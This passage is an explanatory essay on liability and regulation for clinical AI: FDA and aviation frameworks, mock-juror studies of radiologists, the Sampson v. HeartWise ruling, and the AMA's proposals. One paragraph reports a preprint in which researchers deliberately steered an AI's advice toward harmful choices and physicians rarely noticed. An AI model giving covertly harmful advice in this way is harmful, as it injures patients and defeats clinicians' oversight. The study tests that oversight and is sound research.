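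In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on decision-support software. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software that analyzes medical images doesn't benefit, because it still fails one of those conditions. Software that works from written records could benefit, but a doctor who sees only one recommendation may have less reason to consider alternatives.

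Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* that the FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the agency to keep its current approach for generative AI. AdvaMed opposes extra monitoring after sale that isn't based on a product's risk. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring.

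### How aviation grades AI

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a more explicit scale, based on how much authority people keep. Level 1 AI assists a person who makes the decisions. Level 2 AI works in a team with a person and can carry out some decisions under that person's supervision. Level 3 AI decides and acts, and a person steps in only after an alert, or not at all.

A concurrent aid in radiology resembles level 1, and software that reports normal X-rays on its own resembles level 3. MASAI's software is harder to classify because radiologists decided whom to recall, but the software's score determined how many radiologists read each examination.

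EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. They were still a proposal then, and EASA planned further work to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't use EASA's scale. Its 2024 roadmap is a plan, not a regulation. In it, the FAA separates AI that finishes learning before entering service from AI that keeps learning in operation. The FAA also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility has to stay with people.

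The FAA licenses commercial launches but not the missions NASA flies for itself. NASA sets its own requirements for flight software, which are strictest where a failure could endanger a crew. As a federal agency, it must also follow a White House memorandum from April 2025 that requires testing, monitoring and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect, for example, people's safety. It is unclear whether the memorandum would cover Holy Grail, the tool that summarised evidence for the Artemis II launch decision. Officials made the decision, so the answer depends on how heavily they relied on the summaries.

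### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and so caused the injury. Radiologists have traditionally been liable for misread images. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that AI complicates liability, partly because it can be hard to establish how an opaque system contributed to an error.

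There are few precedents, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* announced one such experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make a bleed worse, and suffers permanent brain damage.

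The researchers randomly assigned 282 participants to one of two versions. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result already visible, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) said the radiologist had not met the duty of care. When the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) said this. The plausible range for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points.

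The radiologist missed the same bleed in both versions, with the same result for the patient. Participants may have given credit for the extra effort of a second reading, or for an opinion formed without the AI. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because nobody judged a radiologist who read the scan twice with the AI visible both times. Reading images before seeing the AI's output made little difference to accuracy in the veterinary X-ray experiment, so a hospital that requires it may do more to protect its radiologists from lawsuits than to prevent errors that harm patients. AJMC notes that the benefit in court may not extend to cases where the AI also misses the abnormality.

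*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, Axios, 23 November 2026) reports related results that the same lead researcher, Michael Bernstein of Brown University, published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time when the radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and 78.7% of the time when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the AI had flagged. Both figures were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) appears to describe the same experiment, and reports that half of the participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed.

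These results suggest that liability gives radiologists a strong reason to follow up false alarms, but a weaker one to search for what the software missed. The AI's output becomes evidence against a radiologist who dismisses a correct flag, but it may help her defence if she overlooks a tumour that the AI also overlooked. Bernstein worries that this will lead to defensive medicine, in which doctors order scans mainly to protect themselves. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment described the same pressure.

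Telling jurors how often the AI is wrong could reduce that pressure. Only a third of participants who learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong, sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. The share of alarms that are false is more useful when the radiologist dismissed an alarm. In the German screening study, about eleven in twelve of the software's alarms were false. A juror who knew that might more easily understand why a careful radiologist had dismissed one.

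These participants read a short description, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with one another, so the percentages don't predict how often patients would win in court. The differences between versions are more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Would expert judges be kinder?

In Germany, a court-appointed medical expert often has more influence on the outcome of a malpractice case than anyone else. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared German physicians, who might serve as such experts, with ordinary adults in both countries. It used a case from an earlier American experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the case, an AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy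 for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and she comes to harm.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table gives the averages. The paper prints the German physicians' third figure as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.

| AI's recommendation | Doctor's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
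|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accept | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose | Reject | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accept | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose | Reject | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting a standard dose recommended by the AI than for accepting it. But rejecting that dose also meant departing from normal practice, so the gap may not be entirely due to the AI. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, the doctor had to go against either the AI or normal practice, and participants rated both choices about equally. The AI's advice therefore seems to have made an unusual treatment easier to defend.

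The physicians gave higher ratings overall, but they also rated the doctor lower for rejecting standard advice. Replacing jurors with experts might therefore not remove the penalty for disagreeing with an AI. But this case concerns a choice of treatment, and experts might be more forgiving about how a doctor reads a faint shadow on a scan.

### A decided case

Alabama's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 on a software company's responsibility when doctors had the final say (Justia, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). Nothing in the judgment suggests that the software used machine learning. Joshua Sampson, aged 29, went to a clinic for heart tests after his father died of a heart defect. The clinic sent his measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set rules and reported that his heart ultrasound was within the normal range. He died about two weeks after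 getting his results, and an autopsy found an inherited heart condition.

One of the clinic's doctors testified that, before Sampson's death, nobody had interpreted the actual ultrasound images. HeartWise's contract stated that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". The doctors therefore had the authority to override the report, but nobody had interpreted the images that might have given them a reason to.

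The court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise. It held that the company was responsible for entering the data correctly and having accurate rules, while the doctors were responsible for diagnosis. Sampson's widow had neither alleged nor shown that the company entered data incorrectly or had inaccurate rules. But the court allowed her to pursue a fraud claim over how HeartWise had advertised its tests. It also revived her negligence claim against the clinic and its doctors on procedural grounds, without deciding whether they had been careless. Bettelheim's article on the liability shield says the developer escaped liability because its contract left medical decisions to doctors, but the contract was only one of several reasons for rejecting the negligence claim, and the fraud claim against the company could still proceed.

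The outcome might differ for a patient who could show that the software was faulty. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that US courts are increasingly holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. New EU product liability rules, which cover software sold from 9 December 2026, let people claim for injuries caused by a defect without proving that the maker was negligent.

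### What doctors want to change

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move more liability to companies and hospitals. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports a policy that AMA delegates adopted on 9 November 2026. The AMA will campaign for laws that protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice, and that make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable for defective products. It also wants hospitals to be responsible for harm caused by AI tools they require doctors to use.

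The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a vendor's customer cover the cost of claims (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). Such a clause can leave a hospital paying for a fault that only the vendor could have found.

The AMA's members would benefit from these changes, but its argument is strongest where doctors can't see the problem. An AI might recommend a plausible treatment based on an outdated diagnosis or incomplete laboratory results, and a doctor with no access to those inputs can't check them. Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had a similar problem with their thruster file.

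### Does naming an overseer only move the blame?

Critics argue that a human overseer can become a convenient person to blame. Johns Hopkins researchers, quoted in the November Axios article, wrote that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. They found that people consistently held physicians more liable than vendors, health systems or regulators. The EDPS warns against adding a person to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. It also says operators may be afraid to override a system in case it turns out to be right, and the mock-jury results suggest that this fear is reasonable.

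The objection is more serious if the overseer had little chance of catching the error. In *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, Hudes describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians worked through written cases in neurological intensive care. When the researchers steered the AI's advice towards a harmful choice, physicians made a harmful decision 49.4% of the time, compared with 2.0% when the advice was not steered. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Still, physicians avoided harm in about half of the targeted decisions, so they could resist bad advice without realising it had been manipulated. The study had not been peer reviewed.

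Supporters of individual accountability reply that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with students in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than the others. In the experiment with airline pilots, however, telling the pilots they would be accountable had no significant effect.

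Holding people accountable can only prevent errors that they could have avoided with more care. Taib's experienced readers, working without AI, found most but not all of the cancers that the software missed. It is therefore fair to expect a radiologist to find many of them, but a court shouldn't treat every such miss as carelessness. A clinic's records of how similar radiologists read similar images without AI could help an expert witness judge which misses were avoidable. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that the AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the clinician, the developer and the institution.

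It would make sense to divide liability according to what each party could have prevented. The radiologist would be liable for ignoring a visible tumour when she had enough time to look, the hospital for a worklist too long to read properly, and the developer for a known weakness that it didn't disclose. The AMA's proposed protection for doctors who reject AI advice could weaken the radiologist's duty if it also covered a doctor who dismissed an alarm without opening the image. A narrower law could protect only doctors who had examined the image and recorded why they disagreed. Those doctors could overrule the software with less fear of liability, and patients could still sue a doctor who never looked.
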